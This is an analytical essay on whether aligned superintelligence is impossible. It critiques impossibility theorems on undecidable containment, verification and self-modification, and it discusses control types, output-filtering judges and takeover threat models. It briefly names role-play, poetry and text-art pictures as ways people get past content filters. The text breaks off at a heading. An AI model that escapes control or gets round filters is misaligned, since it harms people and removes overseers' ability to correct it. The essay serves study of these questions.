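# How confident to be that aligned superintelligence is impossible, and how to allow for unknown failures

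## What it means to call aligned superintelligence impossible

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as people intend, or at least in ways that people can survive. It is hardest for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers think that no superintelligence of any design could ever be aligned (an impossibility claim). Others think that a particular system or design will not fail in some stated way (a safety claim). People on both sides speak with great confidence about systems that nobody has built, and they often mean different things by "aligned" and "impossible".

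### Two standards of alignment

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is probably the best-known defender of the impossibility claim. His paper *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) collects more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related problems. They range from AIs that "will not do nasty things" to AIs that do what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster".

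Two standards cover most of that range. Minimal alignment means the system does not cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Full alignment means the system reliably does what people want, or would want on reflection.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, states the minimal standard as a probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. He would accept a powerful system that completes some enormous engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts any survivors as success. He requires the task because, he says, a sponge is also safe but does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. A superintelligence that sat idle would be minimally aligned but useless for his purpose.

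Full alignment is harder to define. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, quotes an attempt at a formal definition by a writer named Worley. Let U_H(x) be the value that humans put on an option x, and U_A(x) the value that the AI puts on it. The AI is aligned if, for all options x and y, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y). In words, the AI never prefers one option to another unless humans do too. This condition is weak enough that an AI that values all options equally meets it, because U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) then holds for every pair. Worley also warns that humanity may not have consistent preferences, in which case there is no U_H to compare with U_A.

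A fully aligned system is normally also minimally aligned, because people do not want humanity to die out. So if minimal alignment is impossible, full alignment is too, but the reverse does not follow. Yampolskiy raises a possible exception in which humanity, after long enough reflection, adopts antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, and a system faithful to those wishes lets the species end. That seems remote from ordinary thinking, but it means the inference depends on an assumption about what people would want.

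### Five claims that people run together

Let d be a design. S(d) means that d is a superintelligence, and A(d) means that d is aligned, by whatever standard the speaker has in mind. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical impossibility | ¬∃d [S(d) ∧ A(d)], where d is any design that one can describe without contradiction | One coherent description of an aligned superintelligence, even an unbuildable one |
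| Physical impossibility | ¬∃d [P(d) ∧ S(d) ∧ A(d)], where P(d) means that the laws of physics allow d | One aligned superintelligence that physics allows |
| No general method | ¬∃m ∀d A(m(d)), where m is a method and d is any physically possible superintelligence | A method that works on every such system |
| No verification | ¬∃d [S(d) ∧ V(d)], where V(d) means that people could build d and establish that it is aligned | One superintelligence that people could show to be aligned |
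| Not in time | ¬∃d [S(d) ∧ A(d) ∧ T(d)], where T(d) means that people build d before a misaligned system ends their chance | People building one soon enough |

Logical impossibility implies physical impossibility, since nothing contradictory can physically exist. Physical impossibility implies the remaining claims, because if no aligned superintelligence can exist, then no method can produce one and nobody will verify one or build one by any date. None of the reverse implications holds. This all assumes that superintelligence itself is possible. If it is not, aligned superintelligence is impossible too, but for a reason that is not at issue in this debate.

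The claim that there is no general method for aligning AI systems means that every method fails on some system. Each system might still have a method that works for it. The method has to preserve the system's abilities and general make-up, since otherwise it could simply replace the system with a good one. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter later published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), makes the point with computer chips. No procedure can tell, for an arbitrary program, whether it multiplies numbers correctly, but engineers still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer can design a bridge that will hold thirty tons without having to determine whether an arbitrary structure would.

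Theorems about arbitrary programs therefore support the claim that there is no general method, but they don't show that aligned superintelligence is physically impossible. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because engineers understand multipliers and nobody understands a large neural network in that way. Yudkowsky himself worried in the same chapter that researchers would accumulate working algorithms without any deep understanding of how the whole system worked.

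Verifying alignment is separate from achieving it, because a superintelligence could be aligned even if nobody could show it. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy compared a flight-booking program with a system that does new physics. A tester of the booking program knows which mistakes to look for, such as a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive. But nobody can list in advance the harms that might come from inventions nobody has thought of. If he is right, testing alone will never show that a superintelligence is aligned, which would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to switch one on.

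*The Control Problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that aligned superintelligence is physically impossible. Machines tolerate and need a far wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do, so the essay concludes that their actions will tend over time to select for conditions that suit machines. A commenter replied that this assumes the AI is misaligned or has misaligned rivals, because an aligned system with no rivals would foresee the danger and do something else. The reply seems fair as far as it goes. To succeed, the argument needs a reason why no system could resist that selection pressure.

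### Counterexamples in two directions

To say that aligned superintelligence is impossible is to make a claim about every design, so one aligned design would refute it. Calling a particular design safe is a claim about every situation it might encounter, and one realistic failure would be enough to refute that. Defenders of either claim can challenge critics to produce a counterexample, but the critics' failure to produce one means something different in each case.

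Nobody has produced a superintelligence of any kind, so the lack of an aligned one is what we would expect whether or not alignment is possible. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that he knows of no patent or paper whose author claims a mechanism for controlling superintelligence. That is decent evidence that the problem is unsolved but weak evidence that it is unsolvable because, as Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out, we learn little about a problem's difficulty from early failures to solve it unless they generate proofs of impossibility.

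If nobody has found a failure in a proposed design, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people looked and whether they would have recognised a failure. To refute physical impossibility, someone has to build an aligned superintelligence or argue convincingly that one could exist, whereas a tester may be able to refute a safety claim in an afternoon. But the failure may also appear only after people have deployed the system, which for a superintelligence could be too late for anyone to use the lesson.

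In 2006, Yudkowsky warned about how broad the impossibility claim is. He was answering people who called friendly AI impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He replied that an AI able to change its goals would not necessarily want to. He compared these people to those who had said that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine or fly to the Moon. Such claims are "quantified over every single approach" that anyone will ever think of. The claim about AI covers every possible mind, including those of humans, some of whom are nice.

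That last remark counts only against a very broad version of the claim, because kind humans show that a mind can be friendly, but not that a mind far more capable than all humans can be. Yampolskiy draws the opposite lesson from humans. In the 2026 interview, he said that people have never managed to make a reliably safe human, and that they have got by because humans are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain any one member. That equality would be gone with a superintelligence.

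### Two senses of "impossible"

In *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that people use "impossible" to mean either that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that he had only ever meant the second. He at first ignored friendly AI because it was "obviously impossible", but later came to regard it as merely extremely difficult.

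He contrasted this with perpetual motion. People understand gears well enough to prove that no collection of gears obeying known physics will make a perpetual motion machine. In a domain that nobody understands, people normally fail to see a solution, even to problems they later solve.

Yampolskiy quotes this distinction and says he is seeking a proof of impossibility. In 2026 he also used the perpetual motion comparison, describing the goal of alignment research as a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a single mistake, however capable it becomes and whoever attacks it. The comparison justifies certainty only if someone has a theory of minds as solid as the physics of gears. The analogy adds nothing to his theorems, so any such support has to come from them.

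### Two kinds of pessimist

A writer can be very pessimistic about alignment without calling it impossible. *AGI Ruin* gives a long list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, is on course to kill everyone. Yet its item −1 reads, "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." Yudkowsky thinks that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turned out to work.

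He illustrates this with an example from the history of neural networks. For decades, most researchers used sigmoid activation functions, which are complicated and fragile. The field then discovered and adopted the ReLU, which is just max(x, 0) and works much better. In his view, today's alignment methods are like the sigmoids. MIRI kept the denial in its own edition of the essay.

Yudkowsky asserts that humans will not align a superintelligence in time, even by the minimal standard. One reason is that they must succeed on the first critical try, since a failure with a sufficiently dangerous system would leave nobody to learn from it. The other is that they must succeed before other developers catch up. He expected that within two years of the leading developer gaining the power to destroy the world, five more would have it. He does not claim that the problem would defeat ordinary human science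 given a century and unlimited retries.

Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim, about what nobody could ever do, but he also sets a much more demanding standard. His 2022 paper concludes that we can hope for safer AI "but ultimately not 100% safe AI". It concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He reasons, correctly, that a solution to the hardest case would also work for easier ones. But proving the hardest case impossible would not prove the easier ones impossible, and his only answer is that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case. He is also less certain in places than in his conclusion. He writes that we "currently do not know the status of the AI control problem" with any confidence, though he may mean the state of knowledge before his own argument.

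Moreover, control and alignment are different things. The 2020 version distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger tells it to stop:

- Under explicit control it stops at once, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls over at a rest stop.
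- Under delegated control it waits for no command, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

In the delegated case the AI is in charge, but Yampolskiy grants that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". A system could be beyond human control and still be minimally aligned.

In the interview, Yampolskiy went from imperfect safety to near-certain catastrophe by arguing that an uncontrolled superintelligence will do something to us sooner or later. Whether this holds for a system that is less than 100% safe depends on how its yearly risk changes. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening stays below 2%. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky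 says an impossibility proof would have to rule out a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds of self-modification. Showing only that the probability is above zero does not rule that out.

### Credence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who holds a thousand claims at 60% credence should expect 400 of them to be false. At 95% she should expect 50 to be false, and at 99.9% one. Raising a credence from 95% to 99.9% takes stronger evidence than raising it from 60% to 95%, even though the probability changes less. In odds, 60% is 3 to 2, 95% is 19 to 1, and 99.9% is 999 to 1. Going from 60% to 95% therefore takes evidence about 13 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and going from there to 99.9% takes further evidence that is about 53 times more likely.

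Most of the numbers that people quote in public are estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, rather than the probability that aligned superintelligence is impossible. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% from Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10% to 20% and said that anybody who produces such an estimate is making "a wild guess". p(doom) combines the difficulty of alignment with the danger of misuse, and some people count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control as doom while others mean extinction. Yudkowsky could consistently have a very high p(doom) and still be almost certain that aligned superintelligence is physically possible. Baumann, another writer whom Yampolskiy quotes, gave a more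 relevant estimate. He put the probability of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 90%, then lowered it to about 80% because thoughtful people disagreed with him.

Yampolskiy does not treat figures like the 99.99% as measurements. When the host of The Great Simplification asked whether he had changed his odds of 99%, he said that the number just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, as one would put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero, and that the separate nines do not correspond to anything. The figure can therefore be no better supported than the argument for impossibility, and someone who finds that argument 60% convincing has no reason to adopt the 99.99%.

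## Mathematical impossibility proofs and what they cover

Most theorems that people cite against the possibility of aligned superintelligence derive from one result about computer programs. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Mathematicians call this question the halting problem, and they call it undecidable because no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. Yampolskiy and others have since applied these results to AI, where they support a narrower claim than that aligned superintelligence is impossible.

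### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which output a program gives for each input, and not on how its code is written. "Never outputs a negative number" is semantic, while "has at most a hundred lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

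Safety is such a property, provided that somebody can define exactly what counts as harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, prove the theorem for this case by turning a perfect safety checker into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and input, always finishes, and answers correctly whether running the program will harm people.
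2. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program B with two instructions: run M on w, cut off from the outside world, and then do something harmful.
3. If M halts on w, B gets to its second instruction and does harm. If M runs forever, B never gets there and harms nobody.
4. The checker's verdict on B therefore reveals whether M halts on w.
5. Since M and w could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can, so there is no such checker.

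M has to run in isolation. Otherwise M itself might do harm, and B could then be harmful even if M never halts.

The general theorem needs only a small change. Suppose that a program that never answers lacks the property in question, and pick some program q that has it. Write a program that first runs M on w and then does whatever q does. It has the property if M halts and lacks it if M doesn't, so anyone who could decide the property could decide halting. (If a program that never answers has the property, pick a q that lacks it.)

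*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also gives a more direct argument. If a verifier V classified every program as aligned or misaligned, someone could write a program that contains a copy of V, runs it on the program's own code, and then does the opposite of the verdict. V would be wrong about this program whichever verdict it gave.

### Programs that come with a proof

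These arguments show that every checker gets at least one program wrong, but not that every checker gets the same program wrong, let alone that every superintelligence is such a program. Like the chip engineers in Yudkowsky's example, a developer does not have to judge arbitrary programs. She can write a program and a proof of its safety together, and discard any draft whose proof fails.

She can also use a cautious checker, which returns either "safe" or "not shown to be safe". Rice's theorem allows such a checker to be right every time it returns "safe", as long as it rejects some safe programs. For somebody deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence, rejecting a safe one is a better mistake than approving an unsafe one. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option by defining a system as containable only if some strategy stops it when it would do harm and allows it to run otherwise.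 Without the second condition, containment is easy, since one can never run the system.

Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own theorem. They argue that an AI can still be built together with a proof of its alignment, despite the lack of a general method. They propose to start from a finite set of components with proven properties and combine them only by operations that preserve those properties, which yields infinitely many proven systems. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts, for example, so one could in principle test it on all 2^L inputs of L bits. For an input of 300 bits, fewer than forty characters of text, that would take more tests than there are atoms in the observable universe. They therefore prefer to filter the output with a judge function that inspects each result and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default.

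The filter works by construction, but only as well as the judge. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice, and for a superintelligence it may be most of the alignment problem. They also describe how easily a developer can lose the guarantee. A language model that stops after a fixed number of steps can be checked, but if someone runs it as an agent in an open-ended loop, nobody knows in advance whether the whole system will halt, and the judge has approved only single outputs. They propose forcing the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), somewhat overstates the result, because halting makes alignment decidable in principle but a system that always halts can still be misaligned.

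In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues prove containment unsolvable "but only for arbitrary programs". Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection and reject it. They say that formal verification works for restricted kinds of software such as train scheduling, but that a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computable program), take the state of the world as its input, and be able to simulate any other program.

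I don't think any reader should find this reply sufficient as it stands.

People routinely write provably correct programs in Turing-complete languages, because these languages can express simple programs as well as complex ones. A program that simulates whatever it receives and then discards the result meets the simulation requirement and is harmless. The theorem applies to a single fixed system only if the programs that system simulates can affect the world, which may well be true of an agent that runs other people's code and acts on the results.

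### A survey of impossibility results

Rice's theorem is one of more than forty results that Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collect and classify. They sort them by mechanism, meaning the reason why something is impossible:

- **Deduction** covers limits on what anyone can prove or compute, such as Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems.
- **Indistinguishability** arises when different causes produce the same data. Somebody who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, and his moves alone do not settle which.
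- **Induction** covers limits on learning from finite experience. By the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.
- **Tradeoffs** arise when people want several things that they cannot have together. By Arrow's theorem, no voting rule satisfies a certain short list of reasonable conditions.
- **Intractability** covers problems that have a solution but need too much time or memory.

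They also sort the results into two domains, formal symbolic models and systems that learn about the world from data. Rice's theorem falls under deduction in the symbolic domain, while the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour falls under indistinguishability in the data domain.

The results about inferring and combining preferences matter mostly for full alignment. A system has to know a great deal about what people want and somehow settle their disagreements to serve them well, but it can avoid killing everyone without solving either problem.

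Brcic and Yampolskiy state which results in their survey have proofs. They mark Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target) as unproven. They mark Yampolskiy's own theorem on the uncontrollability of AI as proven without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions". Its proof relies on paradoxical commands, such as "disobey this command", and covers only explicit control, meaning literal obedience. They point out that the same proof applies to humans, and even to a person's control over himself. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about the special danger of superintelligence.

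A similar caution applies to unpredictability, since a system can be unpredictable in some respects and predictable in others. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus, uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But people who cannot predict a single move of a strong chess program can still predict that it will beat them and that it will not make an illegal move. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

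They conclude overall that nobody can ever prove a system 100% safe, partly because deduction has limits and partly because we don't know the axioms of the physical world. They add that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable," which is a much more moderate position than 99.99% confidence in doom.

### Safe policies and measure zero

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim to go further. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that alignment by machine learning is self-contradictory. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for acting well, but to teach a system those rules they would need examples that only a complete list could supply. This assumes that a learner needs an example for every case, but a child who has practised a few hundred sums can add numbers she has never seen.

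Yao backs the argument with theorems, including a geometric one. A policy is a function from inputs to outputs, and a neural network with n adjustable parameters corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space. Yao counts a policy as robustly safe if it has a safety margin of at least ε. The theorem is that, for ReLU networks, the points representing robustly safe policies have Lebesgue measure zero, meaning they take up no volume. Yao concludes that training will almost surely never find such a policy, and that a search for a safe network with a million parameters would need about 2^1,000,000 samples.

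Even if the theorem were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a set of measure zero can have members that are easy to construct. The rational numbers, which are the fractions of whole numbers, also have measure zero. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in a sequence and covered in turn by intervals of length ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on. These intervals have a total length of at most ε, which can be as small as we like, so the fractions have total length zero. A number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is therefore rational with probability zero, but anyone can write down 1/2. Computers store ordinary network parameters as binary fractions, so every such network ever trained belongs to a set of measure zero.

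Yao also has a theorem about training, that a generic path through the space will miss a sufficiently thin set. But training does not follow a generic path, because gradient descent, the standard training method, follows the slope downhill. For example, the function x² + y² + z² has its minimum at a single point, which a random curve will miss. Gradient descent with a step size of 1/2 lands exactly on that point in one step from any starting point, since x − ½(2x) = 0. Whether training can find safe policies depends on whether developers can give it a slope that leads to them, which can't be determined from the volume of the set of safe policies.

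The theorem is also false. Yao's proof treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the parameters. If a network has a margin greater than ε, then by continuity every network close enough to it does too. These networks are all safe, and they fill a small ball with positive volume. Yao says that some change to the parameters will always bring the margin below ε, but that change may be large, and the proof needs an arbitrarily small one.

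Yao's own experiment is further evidence for this. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Yao presents this as support for the theorem. But if policies that meet this looser standard of safety had measure zero, the expected number would have been zero. At the observed rate, someone choosing at random would need about 270 attempts on average to find one.

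Another theorem is based on counting. There are 2^(2^m) Boolean functions of m inputs, so if only one is safe, the safe fraction is tiny. That doesn't show that a safe system can't be built, because correct arithmetic is also a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Each output bit of a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers is one particular function out of 2^(2^64), and factories make such circuits by the million.

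### Verification in the worst case

Yao's theorem about verification connects checking that a policy is safe to recognising tautologies, which are logical formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. For any formula, Yao defines a policy whose inputs are values for the formula's variables. The policy acts safely if the input makes the formula true and unsafely if it makes the formula false. It is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is a tautology, so a fast method for verifying every policy would also be a fast method for recognising every tautology.

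That problem is coNP-complete. Roughly, coNP contains the problems in which a "no" answer always has a short proof, such as one input that makes the formula false. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves them all. Yao concludes that even if somebody found a safe policy, nobody could feasibly verify that it was safe.

This treats the policy a developer chooses as if it were one of the hardest. Worst-case hardness means that any fast method fails on some instances, and the developer's policy may be an easy one. The formula "(a or not a) and (b or not b)", continued for a million variables, is obviously a tautology, although nobody could test all 2^1,000,000 combinations of values. A person who builds an instance can also know things about it that nobody else could work out. For example, someone who multiplies two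 large primes knows the factors of the product, even if it is too large for anyone else to factor.

Yao replies that the worst case is the right one to consider, because a capable AI with bad aims would search for situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to demand that a system be safe on every input, but not to assume that the developer has picked the hardest possible system to verify. A weaker version of Yao's point does hold. Developers currently choose networks for their performance, without considering what can be proved about them, so they have no particular reason to expect those networks to be easy to verify.

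The theorem also covers less than Yao claims about small error rates. It applies only when the permitted error rate is below 2^−m, because a formula that fails on just one of 2^m inputs has an error rate of exactly 2^−m. Yao thinks society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion. That is below 2^−m only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can easily check all 2^29, or about 540 million, inputs. Yao is therefore wrong to say that this rate falls inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. For larger m, about three billion random tests without a failure would support the required rate with 95% confidence. That is a lot of testing, and it works only if real inputs resemble the test inputs, which an adversary would make sure they did not. But this weakness of testing is already familiar, and the theorem does not add to it.

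Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, similarly shows that deciding a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites both Yao and Agarwal but grants that these are worst-case results, which do not make every restricted system hard to verify. By "not solvable" he means that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, and he accepts that people can solve narrow, well-specified alignment problems. Yao likewise writes that the barriers are "not a declaration of impossibility", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening talk of logical contradiction.

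### Abrupt changes and harmful ones

In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) tries to show that any useful neural network must fail catastrophically. Yao starts from the universal approximation theorem, by which large enough networks can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, then argues that almost all functions are full of "catastrophes" and that a network able to approximate them must contain catastrophes too. Yao puts the density of catastrophes in a model the size of GPT-4 at practically 100% and compares the result to the impossibility of perpetual motion, as Yampolskiy does with his own result.

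In this paper, a catastrophe is a place where a small change in the input produces an abrupt change in the output, whether or not it harms anyone. A program that approves payments up to $100 and refuses larger ones has a catastrophe at the limit, even though its owner intended the change. For ReLU networks, Yao counts the boundaries where individual neurons switch on, but the output doesn't jump at these boundaries. The function max(x, 0), for example, bends at zero without jumping. Adding a thousand pairs of neurons that cancel each other out creates a thousand new boundaries without changing the network's behaviour.

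The argument also fails when it moves from networks in general to a particular network. For any function, some network can approximate it, but that does not mean every network does, just as being able to write a threat in English does not make every English sentence a threat. Yao's appeal to a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney is also mistaken. Whitney showed that typical smooth maps from one plane to another have folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, which do not come close to filling the plane.

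Finally, the numbers come from a formula that contradicts Yao's own definition of safety. Yao calls a point safe if nothing abrupt happens within a distance δ of it. A smaller δ makes this condition easier to meet, so the safe region should grow, but in Yao's formula it shrinks towards nothing. From that formula Yao derives a maximum safe complexity of about 0.00003 parameters, so even a network with one parameter would be too complex to be safe. The paper contains another formula, for ReLU networks, in which the density changes in the right direction.

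Yao's one piece of real evidence is that researchers keep finding adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network give a badly wrong answer. This is a good reason to distrust existing networks under attack, but it does not show that every possible network shares the fault.

### Prompts that no short program can produce

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology bases his argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean that the system answers acceptable prompts and blocks unacceptable ones. He assumes that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts and that a checker accepts a statement only if it has a valid proof. He proves that no checker can verify every truth about the forbidden prompts, and concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy.

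The proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It uses statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. A program can search through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement for some x, and then output that x. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to store, so for large n the program is much shorter than n. If the search succeeded, the program would output an x that only programs longer than n can output. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and the true statements have no proofs that the checker accepts.

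This proof about how far one can compress a prompt is sound, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can recognise the prompt as harmful. A filter can perfectly enforce a ban on prompts containing the word "bomb" by scanning the text, even though nobody can prove how long the shortest program that outputs a given prompt is. Vassilev's conclusion would need an unprovable truth of the form "x is harmful", which he does not supply.

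Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has a further problem. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, and he counts the theorem as satisfied because the statement has no proof. But a false statement should have no proof, and the theorem was supposed to produce a true statement.

Vassilev's case is stronger when he lists the ways people get around filters, such as role-play, poetry and pictures made of text characters. He also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. He grants that his theorem provides no method for constructing attacks, and he advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks and updating their policies.

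### From infinite to finite machines

Rice's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, but every real computer is finite, so checking a finite machine exhaustively might avoid undecidability. Melo and colleagues rely partly on this. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to rule it out using Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A structure is a set of objects with relations between them, and it can represent a computer of a particular size.

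This proof also uses the halting problem. For any machine M, there is a statement that describes a complete record of its run: the starting state, the rule that takes each moment to the next, and a final moment at which M has halted. If M halts, a finite record fits the description, and otherwise none does. An algorithm that could decide whether any given statement is true in all finite structures could therefore determine whether M runs forever.

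Gumbau Mezquita concludes that the impossibility result withstands the objection that real machines are finite, but his own corollary leaves much of that objection intact. He states that exhaustive search can decide safety for any one fixed finite structure. A developer has one machine, or at worst a finite number of possible machines up to some maximum size. Even for an unlimited range of sizes, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every statement, so a particular statement may still have a proof. For example, computer scientists have proved that certain sorting algorithms work on lists of every finite length.

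He answers that exhaustive search would often take impossibly long, giving the example of chess, which has a finite but enormous number of positions. This is a serious practical obstacle to checking a finished system, but it depends on what one wants to check. A programmer can easily ensure that a chess program plays only legal moves, even though nobody can verify by brute force that it always plays the best one.

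### Systems that change themselves

The best reply to these points is that a superintelligence would change after its designers verified it. It would learn and might rewrite its own code, so a proof about the verified version may not apply to later ones.

Gumbau Mezquita gives this reply a precise form. Let Φ be an update rule that takes each program to its successor. He assumes that Φ depends only on what a program does and that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He also assumes that a program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe under Φ. He then considers the property "this program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe". Some programs have this property and some do not, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program. He infers that a system can be certified to remain safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

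The theorem holds, but the inference fails, as a small example shows. Let inputs be the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and call a program safe if it always answers and never gives a negative number. The first program answers 0 to every input. Each update adds 1 to the current program's answer to input 0. The new program gives the resulting number for every input to which the old program gave the same answer as it did to input 0, and −1 for all other inputs. The successive programs therefore answer 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, to every input. They never stop changing, and a one-line proof by induction shows that they are all safe. Yet the update rule is disruptive, because it turns the safe program that returns its input into an unsafe one. All of Gumbau Mezquita's assumptions hold, and the system still has a certificate that lasts forever.

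A more useful rule would be to accept a change only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe and will apply the same rule to its own successors. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker need not be as intelligent as the system it checks. This also weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any adequate supervisor of a superintelligence would itself need an equally capable supervisor, and so on forever. He accepts that restricting the permitted changes can prevent his theorem from applying, though it also reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. He also accepts that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is "an empirical question".

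The reply is still strong in practice. Today's systems learn by adjusting billions of numbers whose individual meaning nobody knows, and nobody knows how to prove each adjustment safe. A system that makes only changes it can prove safe might lose to one that accepts any change that works. Gödel's theorems also make it hard for a system to prove that a successor using the same logic will reason correctly. Finally, a safety proof needs a definition of safety in terms of the real world. All these theorems take such a definition as given, though supplying one may be the hardest part of the problem.

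The theorems in these papers do not prove that aligned superintelligence is physically impossible. A proof based on them would also have to show that no system in any verifiable class could be a superintelligence and that no unverified superintelligence could happen to be aligned, and none of the papers shows either.

| Theorem | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem, as Alfonseca and colleagues and Melo and colleagues apply it | An algorithm that correctly sorts every program into safe and unsafe | A program designed together with a safety proof; a cautious checker that rejects some safe programs |
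| Limits on inferring and combining preferences, in the survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy | Reading preferences off behaviour without further assumptions; a voting rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions | Minimal alignment; full alignment with added assumptions or compromises |
| Measure zero (Yao) | Nothing, because the proof fails; if it were true, finding a safe policy by blind sampling | Building or training a safe policy on purpose |
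| coNP-completeness of verification (Yao) | A fast and exact method for verifying every policy, if no fast algorithm recognises every tautology | Policies chosen because they have short proofs; statistical testing for larger error rates |
| Density of "catastrophes" (Yao) | Nothing about harm | Networks whose abrupt changes are harmless |
| Chaitin's form of incompleteness (Vassilev) | Proofs that certain prompts have no short program | Filters that recognise harmful prompts |
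| Trakhtenbrot's theorem (Gumbau Mezquita) | An algorithm that decides, for every first-order statement, whether it holds in all finite structures | Verifying one machine, or machines up to a fixed size; proving a particular statement for every size |
| Undecidability of persistence (Gumbau Mezquita) | An algorithm that predicts, for every program, whether a disruptive update will preserve its safety status | Systems that change only in ways that somebody has proved safe |

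## Informal arguments that alignment is or is not possible in principle

The theorems do not settle whether an aligned superintelligence could physically exist, so much of the debate depends on informal arguments about complexity, evolution and intelligence. Nobody can check these arguments like proofs, but a reader can write out their premises and see which ones the conclusions most depend on.

### Complexity and control

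The simplest argument for impossibility is that complex things escape control:

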